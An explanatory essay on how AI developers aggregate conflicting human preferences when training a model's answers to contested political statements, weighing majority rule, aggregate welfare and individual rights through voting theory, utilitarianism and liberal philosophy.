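# Should minority preferences override the majority's in choosing what an AI says?

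## How one answer is chosen when people disagree

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a message. It first learns from a very large body of existing writing to predict which words are likely to come next. Its developer then trains it further to give replies that readers find useful and acceptable, using people's judgments of which of several replies is better. People often agree on which reply is better, but they often disagree when the question is political or moral, and a developer who trains one model for many users must still push it towards some replies and away from others. Whether a minority's preferences should ever decide which replies the developer favours resembles older questions in voting theory, utilitarian ethics and liberal political thought.

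A contested statement is a political or moral claim on which informed people disagree and which no agreed method settles. "Party X is fascist" is contested for many real parties, because people who know the party's programme and its leaders' speeches equally well can still disagree about what "fascist" covers. The year the party was founded is not contested in this sense, even if people argue about it, because an archive would settle the matter. A developer has no reason to train a model to give the wrong year, even if most people believe it. No record can settle a contested statement, so people's preferences over the possible answers are a large part of what the developer has to go on.

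### From comparisons to a trained model

A rater is a person who compares or scores a model's answers so that a developer can train the model on the result. Developers turned to raters because many goals are easy for a person to judge but hard to write down as an exact rule, as the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains. When a task has a checkable result, developers can now train on the check itself, but a contested statement by definition offers no such check.

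The usual name for training on raters' comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets it out in four steps:

1. Raters see several answers to the same message and rank them, or pick the better of two.
2. If more than one rater has judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgments, for example by majority rule, which takes the answer that more than half prefer.
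3. The developer fits a reward model to the results. A reward model is a learned function that gives each answer one score, and it can score answers that no rater has ever seen.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce answers with high scores.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, handled this in practice. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person's opinion could enter the data dozens of times. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to just one contractor each, so for those it had no second judgment to combine with the first. When different contractors did judge the same answers, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

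That figure is hard to interpret on its own. It covers every kind of task, most of which have little to do with politics. OpenAI noted that researchers judging summaries in an earlier project had agreed with one another about as often. Few people have deep convictions about summaries, so some disagreement among raters is surely just carelessness or a close call.

The standard method fits a single score to everyone's comparisons and treats all disagreement as noise. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this assumes that raters share a standard and that each conflicting judgment is a noisy reading of it. If raters differ in their values, there is no shared standard, and the score is a collective decision. The developer has made that decision by a rule it may never have consciously chosen. In idealised conditions, this is the Borda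 rule, which ranks answers by how often people prefer each to a randomly drawn alternative.

Research on labelled language data had already moved away from assuming that disagreement is noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work tracing disagreement to ambiguous wording and plural values as well as to error, and work showing that majority voting among raters can under-represent some social groups. But some splits may not reflect a clash of values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters sometimes respond without having any underlying preference. For example, a contractor who has never heard of party X may still pick an answer. A 60 to 40 split in the data can therefore either exaggerate a real conflict or conceal one.

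Developers no longer rely only on raters to choose between answers. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, alongside paid crowd workers who still do "preference selection". OpenAI has tried having a model rank answers by applying the company's own written rules, the Model Spec. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that members of the public agreed with those rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. OpenAI also conceded that a rule such as fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" allows many interpretations, each with its own ranking. Written principles therefore shift the disagreement to how they should be interpreted, and someone still has to resolve it.

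### Why a shared model forces a choice

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) compares the problem to a group deciding where to have dinner. If they disagree strongly, they can split up instead of making the minority go to a restaurant it dislikes. Likewise, if each user had a model trained on her own comparisons of answers, some users could have a model that calls party X fascist and others a model that denies it, without either group outvoting the other.

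The same trained model answers everyone, so training that makes an answer more likely does so for everyone who asks in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) therefore describes the model's replies as "more like policies than individual choices" and recommends imagining the same message arriving from 1,000 different users. Its examples concern dangerous information, where one sender in a thousand might do harm, but the same reasoning applies to contested statements, since a question about party X may come from its members, its opponents, or people who have only just heard of it.

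Developers can let a shared model adapt to each user or answer differently on different occasions, but they must still decide for everyone how far it should adapt or how often each answer should appear. They can also build several models, though Conitzer and colleagues see drawbacks in that: it may divide people unnecessarily, a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may come into conflict. Separate models also leave a problem that the dinner comparison doesn't show. A member of party X gains little from having a model that suits her if her neighbours' model keeps telling them that her party is fascist.

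### Raters, users and the people described

Her case shows why we need to say whose majority we mean. It could be a majority of the raters who supply the comparisons, the users who receive the answer, or the people the answer describes, in this case party X's members and voters. One person can belong to all three groups, but the groups may barely overlap, and a view that is common in one can be rare in another.

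In OpenAI's 2022 project, the contractors and the users were very different groups. The contractors were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, puts the share of Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals at about half and suspects that low labour costs explain it. The users were customers from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's own employees. If party X were Finnish, a vote among those contractors would reveal almost nothing about what Finns think of it. Users have since become a source of training data too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users alongside information from human trainers and researchers. A party member who never uses the product doesn't contribute even in that way.

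Whether the mismatch is a fault depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the wider community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide on the public's behalf, as a "mini-legislature," in which case they need to be a random or representative sample of the public.

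OpenAI's project fits the first description best, because the company chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers and said it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. Under that arrangement, a rater in the minority has misjudged what the company wants, so she has no claim to be heard. Her preference counts in itself only when raters serve as evidence of what the community thinks or when they hold authority. The dispute about minority overrides assumes that raters have one of those two roles, or at least that a developer ought to answer to people outside the company.

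In this section, "minority" means the people who hold the less common preference about an answer, rather than a social group such as a religious or ethnic minority. The two may overlap, as when most members of a small religious group object to an answer about their religion that most other people like. But wealthy and influential people can also be in the minority on a contested statement.

### A hundred people and three answers

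Suppose 100 people use one model, and its developer must choose which of three answers it gives when asked whether party X is fascist. The answers are adapted slightly from Mishra, who used them in an example with two raters and no numbers to argue that individual rights can clash with unanimous preference. Each number below is how much one person gains if the model gives that answer, measured on the same scale for everyone.

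| Answer | Value to each of 60 people | Value to each of 40 people | Total for all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1) "Party X is fascist" | 10 | 1 | 640 |
| (2) "Party X is not fascist" | 1 | 10 | 460 |
| (3) Neutral: X does not fit either label | 5 | 5 | 500 |

Raters' comparisons are less informative than these numbers. Someone who picks answer 1 over answer 2 leaves the same record whether she cares a great deal or hardly at all. Using the numbers also means assuming that one person's gain can be measured against another's, which is disputable. They are useful for seeing what information each argument would require.

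Answer 1 wins under majority rule, by 60 to 40 against either of the others, and has the highest total. A minority override means choosing an answer that most people rank below another available answer, because of what the minority prefers or is owed. Choosing answer 2 would clearly be an override. Choosing answer 3, the neutral answer, would also be one if the developer did it for the sake of the forty, since the sixty prefer answer 1. Compared with answer 1, the neutral answer still favors the forty, scoring 5 points lower with each of the sixty and 4 points higher with each of the forty. If the developer chose it only to avoid bad publicity, the sixty would lose just as much, but it would not be a minority override.

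### Four reasons for an override

People who think the forty should sometimes prevail may have quite different reasons, which they often conflate. These reasons depend on different facts and can lead to different answers. The arguments below support only some of them.

One reason to override the majority is that the minority cares more. In the table, both sides care equally, because each has 9 points at stake between answer 1 and answer 2. If every number for the forty were doubled, the totals would be 680 for answer 1, 860 for answer 2 and 700 for the neutral answer. Answer 2 would then win, although sixty people would still rank it last. This reason holds only as long as the minority feels more strongly. It doesn't support a lukewarm minority, and it counts against an override when the majority feels more strongly.

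A claim of right, by contrast, does not depend on the totals. Suppose people have a right not to have a widely used model label them fascists, and some of the forty belong to party X. That right would rule out Answer 1, even if only one of the hundred people belonged to the party and the other ninety-nine badly wanted to hear that answer. The hard part is showing that such a right exists and that it covers what a model tells other people. Those among the forty who merely sympathise with the party would need a different right to make a claim of this kind.

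One could also hold that forty per cent of the people are owed about forty per cent of the influence, however strongly they feel. A single short answer is hard to divide, so the complaint is clearest over a long series. If the same sixty people and the same forty disagreed about a hundred statements, majority rule would give the sixty their way every time. Coyne notes that people often think a majority decision binds those who lost, particularly when they have the chance to win a range of other votes. The forty in this series never have that chance. A proportional share might mean that they get their way on about forty of the statements, or that the model's answers include several views side by side, an option Conitzer and colleagues take from voting rules that select more than one winner.

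The last reason depends only on how the worst-off people fare. Answer 1 gives forty people a value of 1, and answer 2 gives sixty people that value. Answer 3, the neutral one, gives nobody less than 5. Concern for the worst-off therefore favours answer 3, which is not what the forty were asking for. This concern doesn't depend on their being a minority, since it would protect the sixty in the same way if the developer were leaning towards answer 2.

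*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a paper from OpenAI, suggests that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it may be right to give more weight to raters who belong to that group. Several reasons could support this, and they are easily confused. The group may have more at stake, its members may have a right not to be demeaned, or they may otherwise come off worst. They may also know better than outsiders how such a text does harm, which is a reason to trust their judgment but has no bearing on whose preferences should win. The size of the extra weight depends on which reason the researchers meant. Higher stakes would call for a weight in proportion to them, whereas a right would call for a veto, which extra weight cannot guarantee.

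## Majority rule and aggregate welfare as two different arguments

Among the hundred users in the example, answer 1 ("Party X is fascist") has both the most supporters and the highest total value, so a developer could choose it without deciding which of those facts was the reason. Someone who thinks the majority should decide will keep answer 1 however much the forty mind it, but someone who wants to maximise aggregate welfare, the sum of what each person gains or loses, will give it up once the forty mind it enough. Only the welfare argument requires information about how much each person cares.

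### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, where each member prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. He set four conditions for a rule that turns their votes into a decision:

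1. The rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes, though that result may be a tie.
2. It treats voters equally, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
3. It treats the options equally, so the result reverses if everyone reverses their vote.
4. It responds to changes of mind. If an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Majority rule meets all four conditions, and May proved that no other rule does. To see why, suppose only answers 1 and 2 are available and the hundred people split evenly. If the rule picked answer 1, then reversing every vote would have to produce answer 2. But the reversed ballots still contain fifty votes for each answer, and the result of a rule that treats voters equally depends only on the totals, so it would have to be answer 1 again. The rule must therefore declare a tie. If one supporter of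 answer 2 then switches to answer 1, the fourth condition breaks the tie in favour of answer 1, and it keeps answer 1 ahead as nine more people switch, making the split 60 to 40.

Hansen's *Kenneth O. May* (2009) gives, for each of the four conditions, a rule that breaks only that one. One of these rules requires a two-thirds majority for a particular option, and it would be a natural policy for a language model. The model could call a party fascist only if two-thirds of people prefer that answer, and deny the label otherwise. The sixty would then lose. May's theorem shows that this policy favours one answer, but not that favouring an answer is wrong. Criminal trials favour acquittal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions the presumption of innocence as a case where breaking the third condition may be justified. Anyone who thinks a false accusation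 is worse than a missing one will reject that condition for answers about party X.

The theorem also doesn't account for strength of feeling, because May's ballots don't record it. If each person reported the numbers in the table and the developer added them up, the procedure would treat people equally, treat answers equally and respond whenever someone raised her number. Someone who believes in aggregate welfare can therefore accept everything that makes May's conditions attractive and still reject majority rule.

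The theorem is also limited to two options, and the developer in the example has three. May thought a group could handle longer lists one pair at a time. Hansen recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that this works only if the pairwise results form a ranking, and sometimes they don't. Suppose 35 people rank the answers 1, 3, 2, another 33 rank them 3, 2, 1, and the remaining 32, who strongly dislike answers that avoid taking a side, rank them 2, 1, 3. Then 67 people prefer answer 1 to answer 3, 68 prefer answer 3 to answer 2, and 65 prefer answer 2 to answer 1. Whichever answer the developer picks, about two-thirds of the users would prefer one specific alternative.

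Arrow also pointed out that several rules satisfy May's conditions when there are more than two options. One is the Borda rule, which adds up ranks and can go against a clear majority. The sixty people in the table rank the answers 1, 3, 2. Suppose the other forty ranked answer 3, the neutral one, first, then answer 2, then answer 1. Sixty people would still prefer answer 1 to both alternatives. But when each person compares each answer with the other two, the neutral answer wins 140 of its 200 comparisons and answer 1 wins 120, so the Borda rule would select the neutral answer. The standard way of fitting a reward model follows the Borda rule in idealised conditions, so a developer who uses it can't cite May's theorem to defend the result.

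### Voting as a form of equal respect

May's theorem doesn't explain why anyone should want a rule that treats voters equally, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a moral reason. His paper *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) opposes giving courts the final power to strike down laws that they think violate rights. Waldron accepts that rights matter, but he argues that people who take them seriously still disagree about which rights there are, so a court that enforces rights against a majority is enforcing the judges' view of them. The judges often disagree too, and they settle it by voting among themselves.

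Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost such a dispute and asks why those people got to decide, and why the ones who agreed with her didn't get more weight. Telling her that the decision was correct doesn't answer her, since that is what she disputes. Elected legislators can reply that she had the same say as everyone else in choosing them, and that extra weight for her side would have meant less for other people. Judges have no comparable reply. On Waldron's account, majority decision gives each person as much say as is compatible with an equal say for everyone.

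The argument is a problem for anyone who wants to override the sixty by appealing to rights. Suppose the forty say that party members have a right not to have a widely used model label them fascists, and the sixty deny it. If a committee at the company sides with the forty, it does what Waldron's judges do. The committee may be correct about the right, but the sixty can still ask why a few employees should settle the question.

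Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies that courts don't have to be better than legislatures at identifying rights. He would let either one block laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. A developer could likewise withhold answer 1 if either the users' vote or a separate review went against it. This makes sense only if wrongly withholding the answer is a less serious mistake than wrongly giving it, which is far from obvious if party X really is fascist and people are asking before an election.

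Another objection, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that a majority has no authority over people it doesn't treat with equal concern. Nobody would accept the verdict of a gang of terrorists who voted on his fate, even if they let him vote too. Waldron agrees that voters must take one another's rights seriously, but denies that they must also be correct about what those rights are, since no political system could meet that standard.

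Waldron's case is conditional. He assumes democratic institutions in reasonably good order and a public that mostly cares about rights, and he says the argument fails where these are missing. His assumption about institutions fails for raters because they aren't an electorate. They decide because a company hired them, in OpenAI's 2022 project partly because they agreed with its researchers. Waldron says that judges represent nobody and that their claim to take part is "functional, not a matter of entitlement," which is at least as true of paid raters. A majority of raters might still be good evidence if majorities tend to judge correctly, as Condorcet's jury theorem says they do under certain conditions, but that is a claim about accuracy, not fairness.

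This doesn't mean the company may overrule its raters whenever it likes. Waldron treats legitimacy as partly comparative, and company employees have no better claim to represent the users than contractors do. A vote by a random sample of users would be easier to defend than a decision by either group, though it would still leave out party members who never use the model.

Even a proper electorate shouldn't vote on everything. In a footnote, Waldron credits Dworkin with convincing him that passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on which of them goes overboard. They may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. Voting on whether the model should apply contested labels to political parties at all resembles voting to draw straws, while voting on whether to call party X fascist is closer to picking the passenger. Raters usually compare individual answers, so Waldron's argument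 would support their votes less well than a public vote on the rules behind the answers.

### The minority that always loses

Equal votes can produce very unequal results when the same people keep losing, as the forty do in the series of a hundred contested statements. If people moved between the two sides at random instead, each could expect to win about sixty times. There are 4,000 individual defeats in both cases, and majority rule satisfies May's conditions in both, because those conditions apply to each decision separately.

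Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), concludes that strict majority rule conflicts with political equality, the value meant to justify it. He argues that its defenders overlook the power of numbers. If a group of 100 is reliably split sixty to forty, each person has one vote, but a member of the majority also has fifty-nine reliable allies, enough to win without persuading anyone.

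The Rae–Taylor theorem, often used to defend majority rule, has the same problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each person gains 1 when the decision matches her vote and 0 when it doesn't. If each is equally likely to prefer either option, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected gain. That might persuade someone who had no idea which side she would be on, but members of a fixed minority already know they will be outnumbered.

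Waldron is less troubled by repeated defeat. He argues that having one's opinion rejected isn't in itself an injury, and that some groups, such as Bolsheviks in the United States, always lose without deserving special protection. He separates the "decisional" minority, the people who vote for the losing side, from the "topical" minority, the people whose rights are at stake. A decision can fairly be called tyranny of the majority when it is wrong and the two groups are largely the same people. In the example, all forty are a decisional minority, but only those who belong to party X are a topical one. On Waldron's view, sympathisers outside the party have only lost an argument.

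He does make an exception for minorities that share too few interests with other people to build coalitions. In a parliament, a small party can support another party's farm subsidies in return for help on the issue it cares about most. Raters work separately, and each comparison enters the data on its own, so even a minority with many potential allies can't bargain with them. Raters may therefore become permanent winners and losers more easily than voters do, though how often this happens depends on how consistently the same people disagree.

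Switching to aggregate welfare wouldn't help the forty. If every statement had the values in the table, giving the sixty their way a hundred times would produce a total of 64,000, while giving the forty their way on forty of the statements would produce 56,800. A utilitarian would refuse to give up those 7,200 points unless constant defeat did harm that the table leaves out, such as convincing the forty that the model is their enemy.

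### Harsanyi's case for adding up gains

Utilitarians have long held that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, but at first they said little about why well-being should be summed. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it through choices under uncertainty, which can be used to put numbers on preferences. In the table, each of the sixty people values answer 1 at 10, the neutral answer at 5 and answer 2 at 1. These numbers can mean that she would be indifferent between getting the neutral answer for certain and a gamble with a 4 in 9 chance of answer 1 and a 5 in 9 chance of answer 2.

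Harsanyi's theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person's evaluation of gambles is consistent enough for such numbers to exist, so that a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The moral evaluation of gambles is consistent in the same way.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is a version of the unanimity principle, or Pareto principle.

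The conclusion is that moral value is a weighted sum of the individual numbers. An example with two people and a coin flip shows where the adding comes from. Ann and Bob can each get a good answer or a bad one. In one gamble, heads gives both of them the good answer and tails gives both the bad one. In another, heads gives the good answer only to Ann and tails gives it only to Bob. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of the good answer in both gambles, so by the unanimity principle the gambles are equally good.

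If the outcome in which both get the bad answer counts as zero, the gamble that treats them alike is worth half the value of both getting the good answer. The gamble that separates them is worth half the value of only Ann getting it plus half the value of only Bob getting it. Since the gambles are equal in value, the value of both getting the good answer must be the value of only Ann getting it plus the value of only Bob getting it. Similar reasoning covers larger groups and other outcomes. The argument requires cases in which Ann gets the good answer and Bob doesn't. A single shared model may be unable to produce such cases, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is enough that they are logically possible.

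Someone who cares about equality may object to the coin-toss step of the argument. One gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, and the other always leaves one of them better off. If that difference matters morally, the gambles aren't equally good, even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason of their own to prefer one. Several philosophers therefore keep the unanimity principle when outcomes are certain but drop it for gambles.

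Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. The numbers that describe one person's preferences can use any unit, just as temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling every number for the forty would change none of their choices between gambles, so the doubled numbers describe their preferences equally well. But, as before, the doubling gives answer 2 the highest total instead of answer 1. A developer who knew everything about each user's own preferences could therefore still be unable to work out the best answer from Harsanyi's assumptions.

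The argument lacks a way to compare one person's gain with another's. Philosophers have disagreed about whether Harsanyi's theorem assumes such comparisons or produces them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that it does neither. Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepted the theorem's assumptions had to act as if she could make the comparisons. This is weak support, since people could act that way while weighting people's gains very differently. Mongin (1994) observes that the theorem would matter less if utilitarian comparisons between people needed a separate argument.

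Equal weight comes from an extra principle, impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If a member of the sixty and a member of the forty traded places, the total should therefore stay the same, so their well-being must be measured on the same scale. Harsanyi expressed the idea another way, by asking which outcome a rational and sympathetic observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. With the original table, she would have a 60 per cent chance of being one of the sixty and could expect 6.4 from answer 1, 4.6 from answer 2 and 5 from the neutral answer, which are the totals divided by a hundred.

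Waldron gives everyone equal weight by giving each citizen an equal vote. Harsanyi's impartial observer does so by counting equal gains equally, no matter who receives them, so a person with more to gain has more effect on the result.

Another objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that Harsanyi's numbers come from preferences between gambles and may not rise in proportion to well-being. If the table records well-being and each extra point matters less to someone who already has a lot, we have to transform the points to reflect this before adding them. With square roots, the totals become about 230 for answer 1, 186 for answer 2 and 224 for the neutral answer. With logarithms to base 10, which flatten out faster, they become 60, 40 and about 70, so the neutral answer has the highest total. The theorem is compatible with all of these results. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mongin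 quotes with approval, wrote that "it would be remarkable if a formal argument could establish a moral theory" and that this one doesn't.

### An intense minority and an apathetic majority

Suppose, though, that gains are comparable and that the developer adds them up directly. Answer 1 gives a total of 640. Answer 2 gives 60 from the sixty, plus forty times its value to each of the forty, so the totals are equal when that value is 14.5. If each of the forty values answer 2 at 15 instead of 10, its total is 660, and a utilitarian has to choose it even though sixty people rank it last. Utilitarianism then requires a minority override, without any appeal to rights.

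The threshold depends on the relative size of the two groups. Between answers 1 and 2, each of the sixty has 9 points at stake. There are one and a half times as many of them, so each of the forty needs more than one and a half times as much at stake, or 13.5 points, to outweigh them. Smaller minorities need far more: a single party member would need more than 891 points at stake to outweigh ninety-nine people with 9 points each. Aggregate welfare therefore doesn't reliably protect very small groups, however bad an answer is for them.

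The forty could also get a compromise even if they cared no more about the choice between answers 1 and 2. If the neutral answer were worth 7 to everyone instead of 5, its total would be 700, more than answer 1's. Compared with answer 1, the sixty would each lose 3 points and the forty would each gain 6.

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked what a democracy should do when a majority slightly prefers one policy and a minority passionately prefers another. *Voting Squared* (2015) gives the example of same-sex marriage in the United States, where majorities in various states denied same-sex couples the legal benefits of marriage. Many of those voters had little to lose from changing the law, while the couples had much to gain.

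Majority rule has no remedy for this. It maximises total gain when everyone has the same amount at stake, but when stakes differ, votes need to be weighted in proportion to them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), make this a principle of democracy, holding that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. The principle also gives them a reply to Waldron. Eisgruber, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (2012), says the crucial question is how one gets from equal respect to majoritarian legislatures, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the usual route works only if stakes are roughly equal. Where they aren't, equal power puts people with a lot to lose under the control of people who are hardly affected, which is difficult to see as respect.

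Weighting votes this way also prevents the cycles that can arise under majority rule with three options, provided that the weights are calculated separately for each pair. In the original table, answer 1 beats the neutral answer by 300 to 160, and the neutral answer beats answer 2 by 240 to 200. The margins, 140 and 40, are the differences between the answers' totals, so the pairwise results always form a consistent ranking.

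Unequal votes have a bad reputation, partly because of proposals such as John Stuart Mill's to give educated people several votes on the grounds of their supposedly better judgment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme, and they also deny that feeling strongly is enough to earn extra power. They define a stake as an effect on someone's interests, meaning how well her life goes. A party member who could lose her job if the model calls her party fascist therefore has a large stake, while a man in another country who is furious about the answer may have almost none. This approach differs from adding up the strength of people's preferences, and it bears on whether preferences about what other people read should count at all.

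Arrow held that comparing people's utilities "has no meaning". If so, neither 14.5 nor any other threshold makes sense. His claim seems too strong, because most people would agree that a party member who loses her job over an answer loses more than a reader who finds the same answer mildly annoying. A developer doesn't need an exact scale to see that. But rough comparisons are enough only when one side clearly has much more at stake. If both camps are angry, nobody can tell whether the forty have 1.4 or 1.6 times as much at stake, and the choice of answer depends on which it is. Some methods meant to give precise comparisons assume what they are supposed to establish. Health economists, for example, ask how many people receiving a small benefit would balance one person receiving a large one. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, using the replies to measure well-being assumes that benefits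 to different people add up.

The other objection is that people can exaggerate. If each of the forty writes down 15 when the truth is 10, answer 2 wins, and nobody can check. The sixty would soon learn to do the same. On a scale with a fixed top and bottom, everyone would give the highest score to her favourite and the lowest to the answer she most wanted to defeat, and between those two answers the sum would become a head count again. A developer could instead look for outside evidence of how much people are affected, such as lost jobs or threats, but someone has to judge that evidence, and the losing side can ask that person Waldron's questions too. The risk of exaggeration is a good reason to ignore small differences in reported feeling, but a poor reason to ignore a large and visible harm.

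### Mill's long-run argument for dissent

These sums count only what the hundred people gain or lose from an answer now. Mill gave utilitarians a reason to count later effects too. In *On Liberty* (1859), he made the final test of every ethical question utility "in the largest sense", which includes people's lasting interest in learning and improving. On that basis, he argued that the rest of humanity would have no more right to silence one dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence them.

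He argues that allowing dissent benefits everyone else. The unpopular opinion may be true, or it may be false on the whole but contain a part of the truth that the accepted view is missing. If it is completely false, people who never have to answer it will come to hold the correct view as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it or even quite what it means. Silencing dissent therefore also harms the majority and people who aren't yet born, which gives a utilitarian a reason to protect a tiny minority whose own stake would never outweigh the majority's.

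Mill's argument needs some adjustment here, because nobody stops the forty from speaking when a model gives answer 1. But Mill feared the pressure of prevailing opinion as well as censorship by law, and a model that gives everyone the same verdict could add to that pressure. His argument fits best with an answer that presents the strongest case on each side. It doesn't favour answer 2, which would only replace the majority's verdict with the minority's, and it doesn't clearly favour the neutral answer, since "X does not fit either label" is also a verdict.

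Suppose such an answer were worth 5 points to each of the hundred today, the same as the neutral one. Its total would be 140 points lower than answer 1's, or 1.4 per person. If hearing both cases were worth more than that to each of them in the long run, a utilitarian should choose it over the objections of the sixty. Whether it is worth that much is an empirical question, and the benefit could differ between a live dispute about a governing party and a theory that almost nobody holds. Mill's protection for dissent thus depends on whether dissent continues to do people good. If hearing the minority's case mostly confused readers or helped a violent movement recruit, the same reasoning could require the developer to leave it out.

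## The liberal argument from individual rights

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin objects to arguments that, like Mill's, protect dissent for its long-run effects, because the reasons they give depend on those effects and people's convictions about free speech don't. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to ban neo-Nazi pamphlets rarely bases that on a forecast of society's long-term interests, and a slightly worse forecast wouldn't change her mind. Dworkin proposes instead that people have rights, which others must respect even if the community would be better off ignoring them.

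Applied to a language model, the argument goes like this:

1. Some matters belong to the individual.
2. In those matters, other people's preferences give no reason to interfere, however many people share them.
3. Some of a model's answers touch such matters.
4. For those answers, therefore, the individual's preference decides.

A person's protected sphere is the set of choices that are hers to make, whatever others want. The blogger Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the residents vote on it, the mosque will probably lose, but a liberal would say that they shouldn't be voting on it at all. This argument departs from both majority rule and aggregate welfare, because it gives no weight to how large the Catholic majority is or how strongly it feels.

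### Mill, Nozick and Dworkin on what a right does

Mill's harm principle holds that society may use power over someone against her will only to prevent harm to others. Her own good isn't a sufficient reason, and neither is other people's opinion that a different choice would be wiser or more moral. If their only reason for that opinion is that others feel the same way, Mill wrote, it is only "many people's liking instead of one". The principle covers the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, so it can apply to a company. But it restricts compulsion, and Mill allowed people to reason with someone, persuade her and plead with her. A model that tells a user she is wrong seems to do no more than that.

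The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, which he called side constraints. A page from Pomona College explains the idea with a sheriff who could save more innocent lives by killing one innocent man. A sheriff whose goal was to minimize the number of innocent people killed should kill the man. But if the man's right is a side constraint, the sheriff may not kill him, no matter how many lives it would save.

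Nozick's reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, is that people lead separate lives. Someone who has a painful operation to avoid worse pain later is compensated by the benefit, but someone who suffers only so that others can benefit gets no compensation. The encyclopedia notes that a utilitarian can accept this and still think it rational to reduce suffering, whoever bears it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may give people some protection, but not absolute protection, against being used for others' benefit. If so, a large enough gain for the sixty could still outweigh a right held by one of the forty.

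Nozick's basic rights are also negative, meaning they require people to refrain from doing certain things to one another but not to provide anything. A user therefore has no basic right to an answer, although a contract could give her one. The developer is free to train its model as it likes unless it breaks a promise or violates someone's rights. On this version of the liberal argument, the choice of answer falls mostly within the developer's protected sphere.

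Dworkin treats rights as trumps over whatever goal the government is pursuing for the community as a whole. His main example is a right to moral independence, which means that people should not have fewer liberties or opportunities just because officials or fellow citizens think their way of life is ignoble or wrong. This right excludes certain reasons for acting, so a government could restrict a book because it caused violent crime, but not because it thought the readers had bad characters. The reasoning connects with Dworkin's view that some preferences about how other people live shouldn't count at all.

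The three also differ over who must respect a right. Mill's principle applies to society in general, and Nozick's rights bind everyone. In his earlier book *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin distinguishes rights against the state from rights against fellow citizens and describes free speech as ordinarily both. If a user's right holds only against the state, she has no complaint about what a private company's model tells her, though she might have one if a government dictated the answer or a public school made her use the model.

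### From a private matter to a model's answer

Even if we accept all this, the argument has a gap in its claim that some answers "touch" private matters. Whether to convert to another religion is a woman's own decision, but an AI's answer about that religion may influence her decision without making it for her. To reach the conclusion, we need to show either that choosing the answer is part of her protected sphere or that giving it against her wishes interferes with something in that sphere.

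The main objection is that a shared model's answer is a public matter and so falls in nobody's protected sphere. A person's right to choose the colour of her own bedroom doesn't entitle her to choose the colour of the town hall. If one user in a hundred settled what the model says about party X, she would be deciding what the other ninety-nine read, and their preferences would count for nothing on a question that affects them as much as her. Amartya Sen proved that giving even two people control over separate choices can produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative.

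One reply is that each conversation is private, even though all users share a model trained the same way. The legal researcher Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, worries that letting a majority choose a model's principles could bring "a kind of public imposition of morality" into an exchange between one person and a machine. This is a good reason not to make every user accept the majority's moral views. The obvious remedy is to let users adjust the answers they receive, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends. Letting them do this doesn't give any user authority over what the model tells everyone else.

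A better reply is that rights also limit public decisions. The sheriff is a public official and land use is a normal subject for local politics, but we can still say that the sheriff may not kill the innocent man and that the town may not block the mosque because it dislikes Islam. Likewise, a developer choosing one answer for everybody could violate one person's rights, and she could object to how the decision treats her even if it isn't hers to make.

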